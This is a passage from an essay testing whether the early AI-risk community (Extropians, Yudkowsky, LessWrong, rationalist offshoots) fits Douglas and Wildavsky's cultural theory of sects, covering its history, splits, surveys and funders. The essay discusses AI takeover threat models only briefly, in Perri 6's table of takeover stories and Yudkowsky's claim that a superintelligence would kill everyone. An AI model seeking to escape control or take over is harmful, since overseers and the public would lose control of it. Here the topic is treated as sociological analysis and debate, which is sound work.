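The likeness to a sect extends to how people behave together. At a small transhumanist conference at a British university in March 2016, one speaker told an audience of young academics that the duty to end suffering was too urgent for them to just keep writing journal articles. An anthropologist who joined the session for newcomers remarked that the organizers' search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded rather like talk of God, which the organizers strongly denied.

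The philosopher Émile Torres calls AI development a secular religion with a worldview "just like Christianity". According to The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), Torres means the phrase to arouse suspicion, since it implies that people who claim to follow logic and science alone have a faith they don't admit to. Torres grew up with evangelical expectations of the end of the world, moved on to New Atheism and then joined the pursuit of advanced AI. That history gives Torres inside knowledge of the movement, but also a reason to see evangelical Christianity in it.

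The political scientist Henry Farrell introduced the word "sect". Farrell (2023), in *AI's Big Rift is Like a Religious Schism*, an essay for *The Economist* that he republished as *The Singularity is Nigh!*, described two warring cults descended from Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity. In his account, the rationalists fear godlike machines and debate them as medieval Christians debated angels, with amateur game theory in place of Aristotle. Their opponents worship progress, and the investor Marc Andreessen wrote them a manifesto that uses the words "we believe" 113 times. In a later post on Programmable Mutter, *Vico's Singularity*, Farrell called the choice between the two outlooks "Vinge's Fork".

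This is very good satire, but it supports the sect reading less than it seems to. If investors who love markets and technology can also form a cult, then resembling a religion does not distinguish sects from individualists. Farrell's comparison covers both the hopeful and the frightened, but Douglas and Wildavsky's mechanism is supposed to explain only the frightened.

A better test came in 2010, when a LessWrong member who wrote as Roko argued that a future superintelligence, however benevolent, might torture people who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. Farrell compares "Roko's basilisk" to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the stakes are infinite. Some users said they had first met the idea in Sunday school. A group that needed fear to bind its members could have used Roko's argument, which also gave them a reason to donate. Yudkowsky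 instead banned the subject, saying that the post had done some readers psychological harm, though outsiders still suspected a fundraising trick. A leader who held his followers by fear would be unlikely to ban the subject, but the ban also shows that one man could close a discussion, which should not happen in a group of equals.

### Expecting the end soon

Rayner extended the theory to ask how some groups come to expect the present world to end soon, a question that bears directly on AI. He returned to it in *The perception of time and space in egalitarian sects* (1982). In his thesis, he used "millenarian" only for movements that act on three convictions: that the present age is about to end, that some powerful outside agency will end it, and that all people are moral equals.

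Rayner's example was the Workers' Institute of Marxism-Leninism Mao Xedong Thought, a group of about 25 people in Brixton, south London. In 1977 they predicted that the Chinese army would free the world from capitalism before the end of the year. One member told Rayner that the soldiers would be in London and Washington before the imperialists woke up. About thirteen of them lived together in the group's center, where those with jobs gave it whatever they earned beyond their keep and everybody did every task. Rayner scored them 42 out of 42 for group and 11 out of 56 for grid. According to The Conversation's *Inside the paranoid Maoist cults of 1970s Britain*, they avoided trade unions and isolated themselves, apart from occasionally disrupting other leftists' gatherings.

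Rayner explained the members' sense of time by the way they lived. People in an organization with ranks and offices can divide its past into periods, since they know who held which post and when. A group of equals that settles its quarrels by splitting has a short history with few landmarks. The Workers' Institute was only a few years old, and its members read Marx and Mao as though nothing important had changed since. Rayner argued that when so little separates the past from the present, the future seems shorter too, and a sudden end becomes believable. The group's firm boundary then shields the belief from contradiction. He claimed only that a bounded group of equals is necessary for such beliefs, not that it is sufficient. The history of the particular group has to explain the rest.

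Rationalists' "AI timelines", their forecasts of when machines will overtake people, look something like this. Brennan reports that many rationalists expect artificial general intelligence very soon, and that a mostly rationalist team wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky also expected a sudden change, with a single system leaping ahead of everyone, much as the Maoists expected the army to arrive overnight.

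But the best-known early dates were decades away. Vinge, in Farrell's account, allowed about three decades, and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* gave 2045, forty years after the book came out. Very short timelines seem to have become common only later, when people worried about AI had institutes, companies and a large following. If Rayner's mechanism were at work, the shortest forecasts should have come when the groups were smallest and newest. People also did not have to belong to a sect to expect such machines within a lifetime. The undergraduate essay cites a poll in which AI researchers gave, on average, a 50 percent chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

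The grounds for the dates differ as well. The Maoists worked theirs out from a promise of "order" in a speech by the Chinese leader, Chairman Hua. AI forecasters make claims about what machines will be able to do, which outsiders can check as the years pass. Rayner quotes Douglas's remark that among competitive individualists the prophets of doom "must make good their claims like any other people". The residents of Blume's house, who played calibration games to learn how much confidence their guesses deserved, sound closer to those prophets than to the Brixton Maoists.

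Rayner reserved the weaker term "utopian" for groups that look forward to a new age without setting a date or waiting for outside rescue. The founders of the Singularity Institute fit that category best, if they fit his scheme at all, because they themselves meant to build the machine that would save humanity.

### Warnings from inside

Yudkowsky was writing about cults before LessWrong existed. *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with a news report that Wikipedia's top administrators allegedly had a secret mailing list, had become obsessed with banning critics, and had thrown out a productive user whom one of them took for a spy. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that people who want to organize the world's knowledge must have some deep moral flaw, calling it the usual mistake of blaming character for what the situation explains. The community's own summary, reprinted in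 *[SEQ RERUN] Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, concludes that neither a good central idea nor a foundation in rationality protects a group from sliding into a cult, and that members have to work against it.

Douglas would have approved of looking at people's situation before their character. But Yudkowsky's warning covers every cause, including Wikipedia, whose editors were not predicting a catastrophe. If any group with a purpose can become cultish, such behavior among people worried about AI is weak evidence that they were a sect in Douglas's sense.

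LessWrong users later checked their own community for warning signs. One went through a list of six and thought that two to four applied. A visitor who spent two weekends at the Singularity Institute's house for visiting fellows noticed that people there expected one another to have read most of the Sequences, which looked bad, but also that they disagreed a great deal. Brennan finds that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in running a cult, has avoided community-building projects and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Douglas and Wildavsky describe sect members as directing their suspicion outward, whereas these people directed a fair amount of it at themselves, though this did not protect some of the smaller groups.

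### Splits and breakaway groups

Sects split because they have no settled way of ending a serious quarrel. In his thesis, Rayner counted about seventeen Trotskyist groups in Britain, at least eight of them formed by splits where internal democracy was a key issue. In a Nepali Times interview, *The party immediately to your right is your worst enemy*, he said that members of such groups hate their nearest rival most, because it competes for the same recruits.

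The early AI forums multiplied too, but without the hatred. SL4 held its first live chat on the Extropy Institute's server, and the same people wrote to several lists at once. The founding of Anthropic was closer to a schism. By Farrell's account, some OpenAI staff left to start it because they feared that OpenAI cared more about the opportunities of AI than the dangers. But OpenAI was receiving a lot of money by then, so an account of quarrels among penniless equals explains little about the split.

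More alarming breakaway groups did form in the rationalist community. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen, in a community whose 2016 survey drew more than 3,000 responses. Some apparently did no harm beyond spreading bad opinions, but three did a good deal of harm.

Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the yearly festival in the Nevada desert. Its leader, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, taught that everyone outside the camp acted from hidden selfish motives. When a follower objected to something he had done, the leader would consult several others and send one who agreed with him to change the objector's mind.

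Leverage Research set out to build a complete theory of the mind. Its researchers lived together, dated one another and put one another through "debugging" sessions that could last six hours or more. They began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and many came to think that the occult had real power. The organization split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

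The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists, took their nickname from a blogger who wrote as Ziz. Brennan's article links them to six violent deaths. By its account, members stabbed their landlord with a sword, and the landlord, the main witness against several of them, was later killed. The man police arrested for the killing had read Ziz's blog but, according to the newsletter The Ruffian, had never met her. A gunfight in Vermont killed a Border Patrol agent and a member of the group, and another member's parents died of gunshot wounds at home in Pennsylvania.

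Cultural theory explains some of this. In all three groups, members came to see outsiders as ignorant or wicked, and at Leverage a quarrel that members had no accepted way to settle broke the group apart. Other details fit badly. Leverage hardly ever expelled anyone and instead moved difficult people from one research group to another. Rayner treats such transfers as a sign of ranks and separate posts, because a true sect can only expel people. The demons also fit badly, because the theory places a sect's enemy outside it, in powerful institutions, while the Leverage researchers found theirs in one another's heads.

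Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the trouble came from beliefs. The Zizians had argued for years, seriously and coherently, for an unusual version of decision theory, the formal study of choice, under which a person should always escalate when threatened. Brennan thinks they became violent because they believed it. Cultural theory holds that the way a group is organized shapes what its members believe, so it has trouble explaining the man with the blog, who had almost no group around him to shape his beliefs.

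The stakes of AI did bind people together. An interviewee who knew the Zizians said that AI risk gave them "a story in which they matter", and people who could not get work in AI safety sometimes joined any project that seemed to offer them a part in it. This is the bond that Douglas and Wildavsky described. But members had taken the belief from the Sequences before these closed groups formed, and it may have helped to create them. The theory requires the opposite order, in which the group forms first and then selects its risks.

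Blume was depressed, lonely and out of work when he arrived at the house, and he believed in the cause as sincerely as anyone. The residents learned to drive and found programming jobs, and he got better. Brennan concludes that groups stayed healthy when they had tasks in the outside world and went wrong when they spent their days dissecting one another's feelings. Members' vulnerability alone did not determine which groups went wrong. Rayner had made the same point about poor and excluded people, since deprivation is widespread but millenarian movements are rare.

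Brennan knows the community intimately, which brought unusual candor but also obvious limits, as the interviewees included former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. One interviewee doubted that rationalists are more dysfunctional than other people and thought they were just more interesting about it, but nobody has compared the rates of dysfunction. The Ruffian reports that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians. Disapproval can also isolate a group further. People at Leverage had to defend it whenever they went to a rationalist party, so they went to fewer, and the group became more closed.

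### What a likeness can prove

The undergraduate critic is 95 percent sure that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious ones, and argues that they deserve less trust for that reason. Every past prediction of the end of the world has failed, so anyone making a new one has to show why it is different. The essay contains part of the answer, which is that nobody would be left to record a prediction of human extinction that came true. Survivors will therefore always find that past predictions of extinction failed, whether the danger was large or small.

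The essay's other evidence is a history of broken promises by AI researchers, from the disappointments of the 1960s to a Japanese project that cost $850 million and ended quietly in 1992. AI researchers have since kept enough of their promises that this argument is now much weaker. The contrast with climate science is fairer. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming and ten came close to the observed rate, while the people who worried about AI in 2005 had no comparable record.

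Yet climate change is also vast and hard to reverse, and many of those who campaign about it belong to the kind of voluntary group that Douglas and Wildavsky placed on the border. A danger can be the kind a sect prefers and still be well supported by evidence. The critic seems to accept this, and ends by calling AI a very real risk to humanity on other grounds.

AI risk's resemblance to an apocalypse also does not show that a group needs one. The Extropians kept their mailing list going for years without making an apocalypse their main topic, and LessWrong attracted its first users while it banned discussion of Friendly AI.

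## The case that they were individualists and do not fit

Most of the people who worried early about AI came through the Extropians, who favored markets and new technology. Under cultural theory, they count as individualists and should have been among the last people to fear a machine. In the theory, individualists welcome new technology because they think nature is robust and expect people to recover from their mistakes. Members of a sect think nature is fragile, and they look for harm in artificial things made by large organizations. Michael Thompson and others who later developed the theory pictured nature as a ball. Individualists imagine it at the bottom of a bowl, where it rolls back after any push. Sects imagine it balanced on an upturned bowl, where one careless push sends it off for good. A superhuman AI that people get only one attempt at building fits the sects' picture. If the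 Extropians saw AI this way, the theory is wrong about who would fear it.

### What the Extropians believed

In July 1996, More explained to newer subscribers of the mailing list what Extropians held in common "to various degrees" (*The Extropian Principles*, More 1996). The five principles were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, which is order that arises without a planner, as prices do in a market. More called Extropians "rational individualists" who wanted neither to rule nor to be ruled, and he doubted that any group of experts could understand an economy well enough to control it. He especially objected to governments deciding for people which experiments on their own bodies were safe.

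More's attitude to environmental danger closely matched the individualist category in Douglas and Wildavsky's scheme. He thought that prices, ingenuity and migration into space would overcome shortages, and he opposed an "apocalyptic environmentalism which hallucinates catastrophe". He listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that would change lives for the better, and wrote, "Profound technological innovation excites rather than frightens us." His recommended books included Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource*, which argues that human inventiveness makes resources effectively unlimited.

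In the same document, More also favored "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", which leaves a little room for worry. But subscribers did not have to accept the creed he described.

More kept his commitment to markets as he revised the principles. In September 1998 he answered an objection that a draft of the next version favored one social technology over others. He wanted to keep "an explicit Extropian favoring of markets", according to *Extropian Principles 3.0*, though he did not regard existing businesses as ideal. The following month More (1998) announced that "Open Society" had replaced "Spontaneous Order" as a principle, and he invited subscribers to send more comments until the end of October.

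The Ottawa Citizen (1995) also traced the Extropians' economics to Rand and Friedrich Hayek, the economist of spontaneous order. It described T-shirts, a special handshake, the greeting "Upward and Outward!" and members who took new names. Max More, for example, was born Max O'Connor. These customs set members apart from outsiders, so the Extropians had a little more group feeling than traders in a market do. Following these customs took little commitment, though, compared with sharing a house and wages as the Brixton Maoists did.

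### The argument of September 1998

In September 1998 Hanson persuaded Vinge to answer the list's questions about the Singularity, and relayed his messages. Hanson asked why anyone expected progress to become so fast. He pointed out that economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, and that computers had become far faster in the past century with little effect on growth.

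The clearest argument for explosive growth that Hanson could find was in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. If computer speeds double every two years, and computers as capable as people take over the research, the next doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the following doublings take one year, six months, three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, at which point computing power becomes infinite on paper. Hanson replied that the pace of improvement had not followed the number of people working on computers, and he doubted that doubling the number of researchers would halve the wait for faster machines.

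Yudkowsky conceded that the calculation was only an illustration of feedback. He thought the stronger reason to believe in the Singularity was that an AI could improve the quality of its own thinking as well as its speed. He then gave a more personal reason: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." With computing power equal to a human brain and something like the Manhattan Project behind him, he expected to succeed within five years and the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

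Subscribers mostly mentioned danger in passing. Hal Finney compared people facing a superior intelligence to butterflies, which know nothing about human society but sensibly keep away from large animals. Damien Sullivan argued that companies and markets already made things that no single mind could grasp, so in a sense the Singularity had already happened. Mitchell Porter said he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin. He reported that a superintelligence would not raise humans to its own level, and that whether it would leave them alone "remains uncertain".

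These people all liked markets and technology, but they disagreed about how suddenly superhuman AI would arrive, a question that later became central to the case for AI risk. Yudkowsky thought professional training explained the disagreement. In his parody of the King James Bible, the economist foresees rapid but knowable progress, the programmer foresees the foundations of the world torn down, and students of popular ideas dismiss it all as "another apocalypse meme". If he was right, the kind of group a person belonged to explained little about how suddenly they expected superhuman AI to arrive.

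### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *Raised in Technophilia* that he was raised a technology enthusiast. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a century earlier, the authorities would have banned cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine, Yudkowsky read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle argued against predictions of famine, exhausted resources and nuclear disaster. The book was also on More's reading list for Extropians.

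In his 2008 essays, Yudkowsky says that when he was younger he assumed a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what was right. On that assumption, the best thing anyone could do was build it quickly. This outlook was behind his 1999 mailing list and, at first, the Singularity Institute. In 2001 he still planned to build such a machine but no longer took its goodness for granted. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked whether a mind beyond the human level would be benevolent or hostile, and described design features he thought would make it benevolent.

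Yudkowsky dates the real break to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw the harm they might have done. He had already persuaded at least one other person who wanted to build AI to take the problem seriously. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recounts how the man cried out that he had almost destroyed the world and called himself a villain, a kind of remorse Yudkowsky regarded as a trap.

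He wrote this account six years later to teach readers to change their minds, so he had a reason to make the story instructive. But the confident message of 1998 and the anxious design of 2001 both survive, and they support the account's outline.

Yudkowsky kept his faith in technology when he changed his mind about AI. In 1998 he had called intelligence "the source of all potency and power", and he never gave up that view, but he no longer believed that a powerful intelligence would also be good. Wildavsky's environmentalists distrusted a technology because they distrusted the organizations behind it, whereas Yudkowsky came to fear AI because he expected more of it than almost anyone else did. Someone who loves technology can come to fear AI in this way without joining a sect.

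Yudkowsky also did not have to break with people who disagreed with him. He and Hanson resumed their 1998 argument in 2008, on much the same question, and Yudkowsky's own institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). By then, Hanson was also a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the two main institutes studying the danger, although he was a leading skeptic of the idea that it would arrive suddenly.

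### Four old friends in 2026

In *AI and Human Change* in December 2025, Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist writer and prominent member of the old list, invited people to watch "Four longtime friends with different views". She, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky met online on 9 January 2026.

Yudkowsky defended the thesis of his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers cannot see why current AI systems behave as they do, and he thinks a superintelligence built by such methods would kill everyone, even if it hated no one. More answered that everybody is already dying of old age, so people will also die if nobody builds an AI that might cure aging. He also doubted that many AIs with different training would all turn against people, and asked why they would not make trade-offs instead, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the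 video. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, is as dangerous as one with a single goal. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many things but will not give you a billion dollars.

Sandberg took a position between them. He thought that several imperfect safeguards, layered so that each covers gaps in the others, might be enough, but he admitted that the layers would eventually fail. Vita-More wanted people to give some weight to machines' preferences. She told the others that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, but that they were "not aligned."

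Two of Yudkowsky's proposals are especially relevant to the theory. He placed some hope in the thoroughly transhumanist idea of making humans more intelligent or copying human minds into computers, because many humans start out friendly and observers can check whether they stay so. But he also wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb the data centers of any country that built a superintelligence. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he would count the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

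More objected that only an authoritarian world government could stop AI, and that such a government would itself be an existential threat. Yudkowsky said they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That seems only partly right. Both men want longer lives and greater minds, but they disagree about how much force a government may use, and More's answer comes directly from his 1996 principles. In this debate, individualism explains More's opposition to the remedy much better than it explains who believes AI is dangerous.

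Mindplex's reviewer, a self-described hardline supporter of AI, saw a growing tension between "doomers" and transhumanists, but also called the event an Extropian revival festival, with the same people discussing the same issues as in the late 1990s.

### A takeover story for every outlook

The British social scientist Perri 6, whose surname is the numeral, applied cultural theory to fears of an AI takeover as early as 2001. His paper, *Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence, Part I*, appeared in *Information, Communication and Society*. In a table, he matched each of the theory's worldviews with its own story of how machines might take over. He also concluded that people had overstated the takeover scenario.

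The stories would differ because, according to Douglas and Wildavsky, each type fears different things. People who value ranks and rules might fear machines that escape their proper supervisors. Sects might fear companies and armies that use machines to dominate everyone else. An individualist might fear a single machine with a monopoly on power and no competitor to restrain it. The Extropians knew this last idea well. Bostrom had proposed that the world might end up under a single supreme decision-maker, which he called a "singleton", and in September 1998 Porter joked about the thesis without needing to explain it.

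This approach lets the theory accommodate the Extropians, who could be individualists and still fear a takeover. But if every kind of group has a takeover story, believing in one does not make a group a sect. The theory would then explain which version of the danger a group prefers, but not why some groups talked about it for twenty years while most people with the same outlook ignored it.

Perri 6's verdict on the scenario has to be assessed separately, because a table of worldviews can show who would find a story attractive but not how likely it is. He was also judging the AI of 2001. Machines have since acquired abilities that nobody could test then, so his conclusion needs a new argument.

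### What a survey found

The best-matched survey is *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022), which questioned 3,524 American adults in May 2021 and 425 students who had just taken a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech. Most of the students worked in computing, about 12 percent of them directly in AI. Respondents rated four statements about individualism and four about egalitarianism, adapted from Kahan's scales. They then said whether they supported using AI, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it, both in general and for applications such as medical diagnosis, policing and weapons.

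Individualism was associated with greater support for using AI, as the theory predicts. Egalitarianism tended to be as well, although studies of other technologies had usually found the opposite. Egalitarians in the general public were even more favorable to AI weapons, while those among the students were less favorable. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that some people may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies.

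The study measured how much the values mattered by comparing its full statistical model with a version that left out the direct links from values to opinions about AI.

| Opinion about AI | Variation explained, full model | Variation explained, links from values removed |
|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 27% | 13% |
| It will benefit society | 26% | 11% |
| Support for its use | 47% | 46% |
| Support for careful management | 24% | 9% |
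| Support for government regulation | 20% | 8% |

These differences are larger than the few percent that Sjöberg found for Dake's questionnaire. But they overstate the case for Douglas's types, because the model's "values" also included general aversion to risk and skepticism about technology. Measuring skepticism about technology comes close to asking people whether they dislike AI. Support for use barely changes because both versions of the model keep the links from expected benefits to support, and those benefits account for most of the model's predictive power. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also urge caution about the figure for use.

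The students were less individualist than the public, by about half a point on a standardized scale, and more egalitarian, by about a quarter of a point. A simple version of the theory would predict that they support using AI less, but their support was 1.17 points higher on a five-point scale. They were also younger, richer and better educated, which could explain much of the gap.

The survey does not settle the argument about the Extropians because it included no questions about human extinction. Someone who welcomes AI in hospitals may still expect a superintelligence to be lethal. Yudkowsky, for example, has combined hopes for technology with that expectation.

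*Conditional Values* (2026), a newer study, is better designed to detect such combinations. It groups people by their social position and their other values, leaving out their opinions of AI, and then looks within each group for what separates those who favor AI from those who do not. The same method would suit the Extropians, who disagreed despite having very similar values. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), another American survey, links concern about AI to whether people favor precaution or unrestricted innovation, to their trust in science, and to their experience of using chatbots. Yudkowsky and More are now divided over something close to the choice between precaution and unrestricted innovation.

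### Did the worriers leave to form a sect?

Defenders of cultural theory could accept everything so far and say that the worriers stopped being individualists when they left a loose network for a smaller, more closed group, and became alarmed there. The order of events gives this some support, since the theory requires closer organization to come before alarm. Yudkowsky set up his restricted list in April 1999, when he still wanted to hurry the Singularity along, and he recognized the full danger only in 2002.

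The purpose of the 1999 list weakens this argument. The list gathered people who wanted superhuman AI sooner, but a sect in Douglas and Wildavsky's sense should distrust such a machine from the start. Tansey and O'Riordan allow that a shared hope can also bind a group, but a defender of the argument still has to explain why that hope turned into fear. Yudkowsky's explanation is that he found a mistake in his own plans, which involves no trouble with the group.

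If members had needed the danger to hold them together, they should also have agreed about it, and on SL4 they never all did.

The move was also hardly a departure, since the same people kept writing to both lists. More than twenty years later, people on both sides could still describe themselves as old friends, which the theory would not predict for a sect and its deserters.

The people who joined the narrower lists were probably already the most interested in superhuman AI, so even a strong link between membership and worry might only reflect who chose to join. A better test would follow individual subscribers through the surviving archives and check whether their messages became more fearful after they moved, compared with those of similar people who stayed.

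Yudkowsky's politics later changed. His first plan, to build a safe machine himself, met Klausner's condition that a libertarian doomsdayer not use force. His later proposal, a treaty that two great powers would enforce with bombs, fails it. But a sect would not propose such a treaty either, because it relies on the largest and most hierarchical organizations in the world, which a sect would trust least. He also proposed it long after he became alarmed, so it cannot show what kind of group he belonged to in 2002.

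## The case that they stood close to money and power

The communities that first worried about AI risk don't look much like the border groups Douglas and Wildavsky described, which criticize the center from outside. Founders of PayPal and Skype gave money to the Singularity Institute, Oxford set up an institute under Bostrom, and people who had taken up these communities' ideas later founded some of the leading AI companies. Several critics conclude that these groups were insiders and that their worry spread because it suited people with money.

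If the critics are right, the sect reading fails and cultural theory has a problem too. Douglas and Wildavsky expected the center to be complacent, but some of its richest members were funding the warnings about AI.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp (2024) say in *Democratising Risk* that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field that grew out of Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s since it began. They trace this approach to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, no matter whose. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

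Bostrom's original definition of existential risk covers lost potential as well as extinction. Cremer and Kemp point out that if people lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years without much new technology, this definition would put that future in the same class as a nuclear war that killed everyone. They think few people would agree. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Yet people in the field speak for humanity as a whole. The field's main centers are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the millionaires and billionaires who fund it often advise it as well.

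Cremer and Kemp's best example of how these values affect policy is *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, which ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years. Ord acknowledges that slowing or halting AI could reduce the danger, but he recommends research on how to build safe AI, and a British think tank repeated this advice to the government. Cremer and Kemp find the recommendation strange coming from someone so worried. They suggest that Ord either assumes the technology is inevitable or wants people to build it.

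A sect should want smaller, more equal institutions and despise technical fixes, so Ord's advice fits an insider better. Cremer and Kemp call their approach an ideal type, which individual writers match to different degrees. They show that the ideas were convenient for rich technologists, but that does not explain how anyone came to hold them. Boholm made the same objection to Douglas.

### From transhumanism to the AI companies

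The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres tell a longer story in a 2024 article in the online journal *First Monday*. Jaiswal's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), lists their evidence: the writings of leading figures in the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), investigative reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

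"TESCREAL" is an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, in roughly the order they appeared. Singularitarians want to bring about the Singularity, and modern cosmists expect people to merge with machines. According to Torres's Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, rationalism came from transhumanists who wanted to think better, effective altruism applied similar methods to ethics, and longtermism emerged when effective altruists noticed how many people might live in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace all seven back to the eugenics movement, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. They also find similar attitudes today, such as a preoccupation with IQ.

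The claim about people holds up well, since the same few dozen names recur from the Extropians to LessWrong. The label is looser, because Torres applies it to anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies. It therefore covers both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who regards building AI as a moral obligation. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the term is informative at all. It does identify a milieu, but like Farrell's comparison with religion, it covers both people who fear AI and people who are hopeful about it. Torres answers that both groups want the same technological paradise, which is true of many of them but doesn't explain why some are afraid.

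Gebru and Torres also argue that a firm that talks about extinction can present itself as a guardian of humanity and draw attention away from the harm its products already do. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, likewise argues that terms like "catastrophic risk" mainly serve particular commercial and political interests. That may be a fair description of a company in 2023, but the subscribers to SL4 had no product to protect.

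### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the same issue of *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton asked the narrower question of how the AI safety community keeps itself going. They use "epistemic culture" to mean the shared habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge.

The researchers began in 2022 with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up before his company collapsed and he was convicted of fraud. They then studied four activities, according to the announcement of a talk at CITP, Princeton's technology policy center: online community-building through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

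Ahmed describes how the AI safety community works in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the philosophy podcast Overthink. Most newcomers have studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy. They read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*. Members post research on forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly because everyone feels the matter is urgent. The community has its own charities, think tanks and polling organizations, whose polls give journalists and officials figures on how many people fear AI.

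Some people joined without thinking much about the ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that computer science professors took Future Fund money to get out of a term's teaching and saw the money as just another grant. Ahmed also kept meeting people in effective altruist clothing who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Cultural theory requires this order, in which people join a group before they adopt its beliefs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds, citing Ahmed's study, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. Those are signs of a strong group, whatever its income.

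But Ahmed saw all this in 2022 and later. By her own account, the community was not very big when she started, and as a graduate student at Berkeley she had known its members as a tight cluster on the edges of academic conversation. Her study is good evidence of how a small group turns money into influence, but her memories of the years before the money describe something closer to what cultural theory calls the border.

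### Who paid, and when

Thiel was the Singularity Institute's first famous donor. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his arrival to Tyler Emerson's time as executive director, from 2004 to 2009, when Emerson also moved the institute to the Bay Area. In December 2010 Thiel presented it to a group of wealthy people along with seven other organizations, including the Seasteading Institute, which promotes settlements at sea, and the SENS Foundation, which works on aging. He promised to match what each guest gave, up to $1,000 per organization. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* estimated that 200 people came, so the institute could have received at most about $200,000 in matching funds. The other organizations presented suggest that Thiel saw the institute as one more bold technology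 project, and perhaps not mainly as a warning about AI.

Later donors gave far more. Open Philanthropy, which gives away much of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, became the largest supporter of the institute, by then renamed MIRI. The largest gift was the $665 million in cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave to the Future of Life Institute. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, draws attention to this gift.

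| Year | Donor | Recipient | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Thiel | Singularity Institute | At most about $200,000 in matching gifts | Xconomy |
| 2013 | Thiel | MIRI | At most $250,000 in matching gifts | MIRI |
| 2015 | Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million | Pueyo |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $2.65 million over two years | Open Philanthropy |
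| 2021 | Buterin | Future of Life Institute | $665 million | DAIR |

The table leaves out many smaller gifts. MIRI's *Top Contributors* counts 4,813 contributors over the institute's history. Its totals for the largest recent ones are $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, $5.4 million from Buterin and $1.6 million from Tallinn.

The money was small until about 2015. The 2017 grant alone was worth $1.25 million a year, five times the most that Thiel's 2013 offer could have raised. Influence came later. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and estimated that safety research rose from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Silva attributes the rise to political and monetary influence. Even Torres, in the reference entry *TESCREAL*, dates the movement's great influence in Silicon Valley only from about 2015.

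The donors also came after the idea. The Singularity Institute was four years old when Emerson took over. Yudkowsky had recognized the danger in his own plans by the end of 2002, so he can't have got the idea from Thiel.

Defenders of the insider reading can fall back on the smaller claim that donors decided which worriers lasted, and I think that claim is a good one. The association that Good proposed in 1970 was never formed. Thirty years later, a similar project found donors in California who had made fortunes in software and liked long bets. They might have liked the project less if it had demanded an end to AI research from the start. This is a guess, and the sums they gave cannot confirm it.

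### The companies

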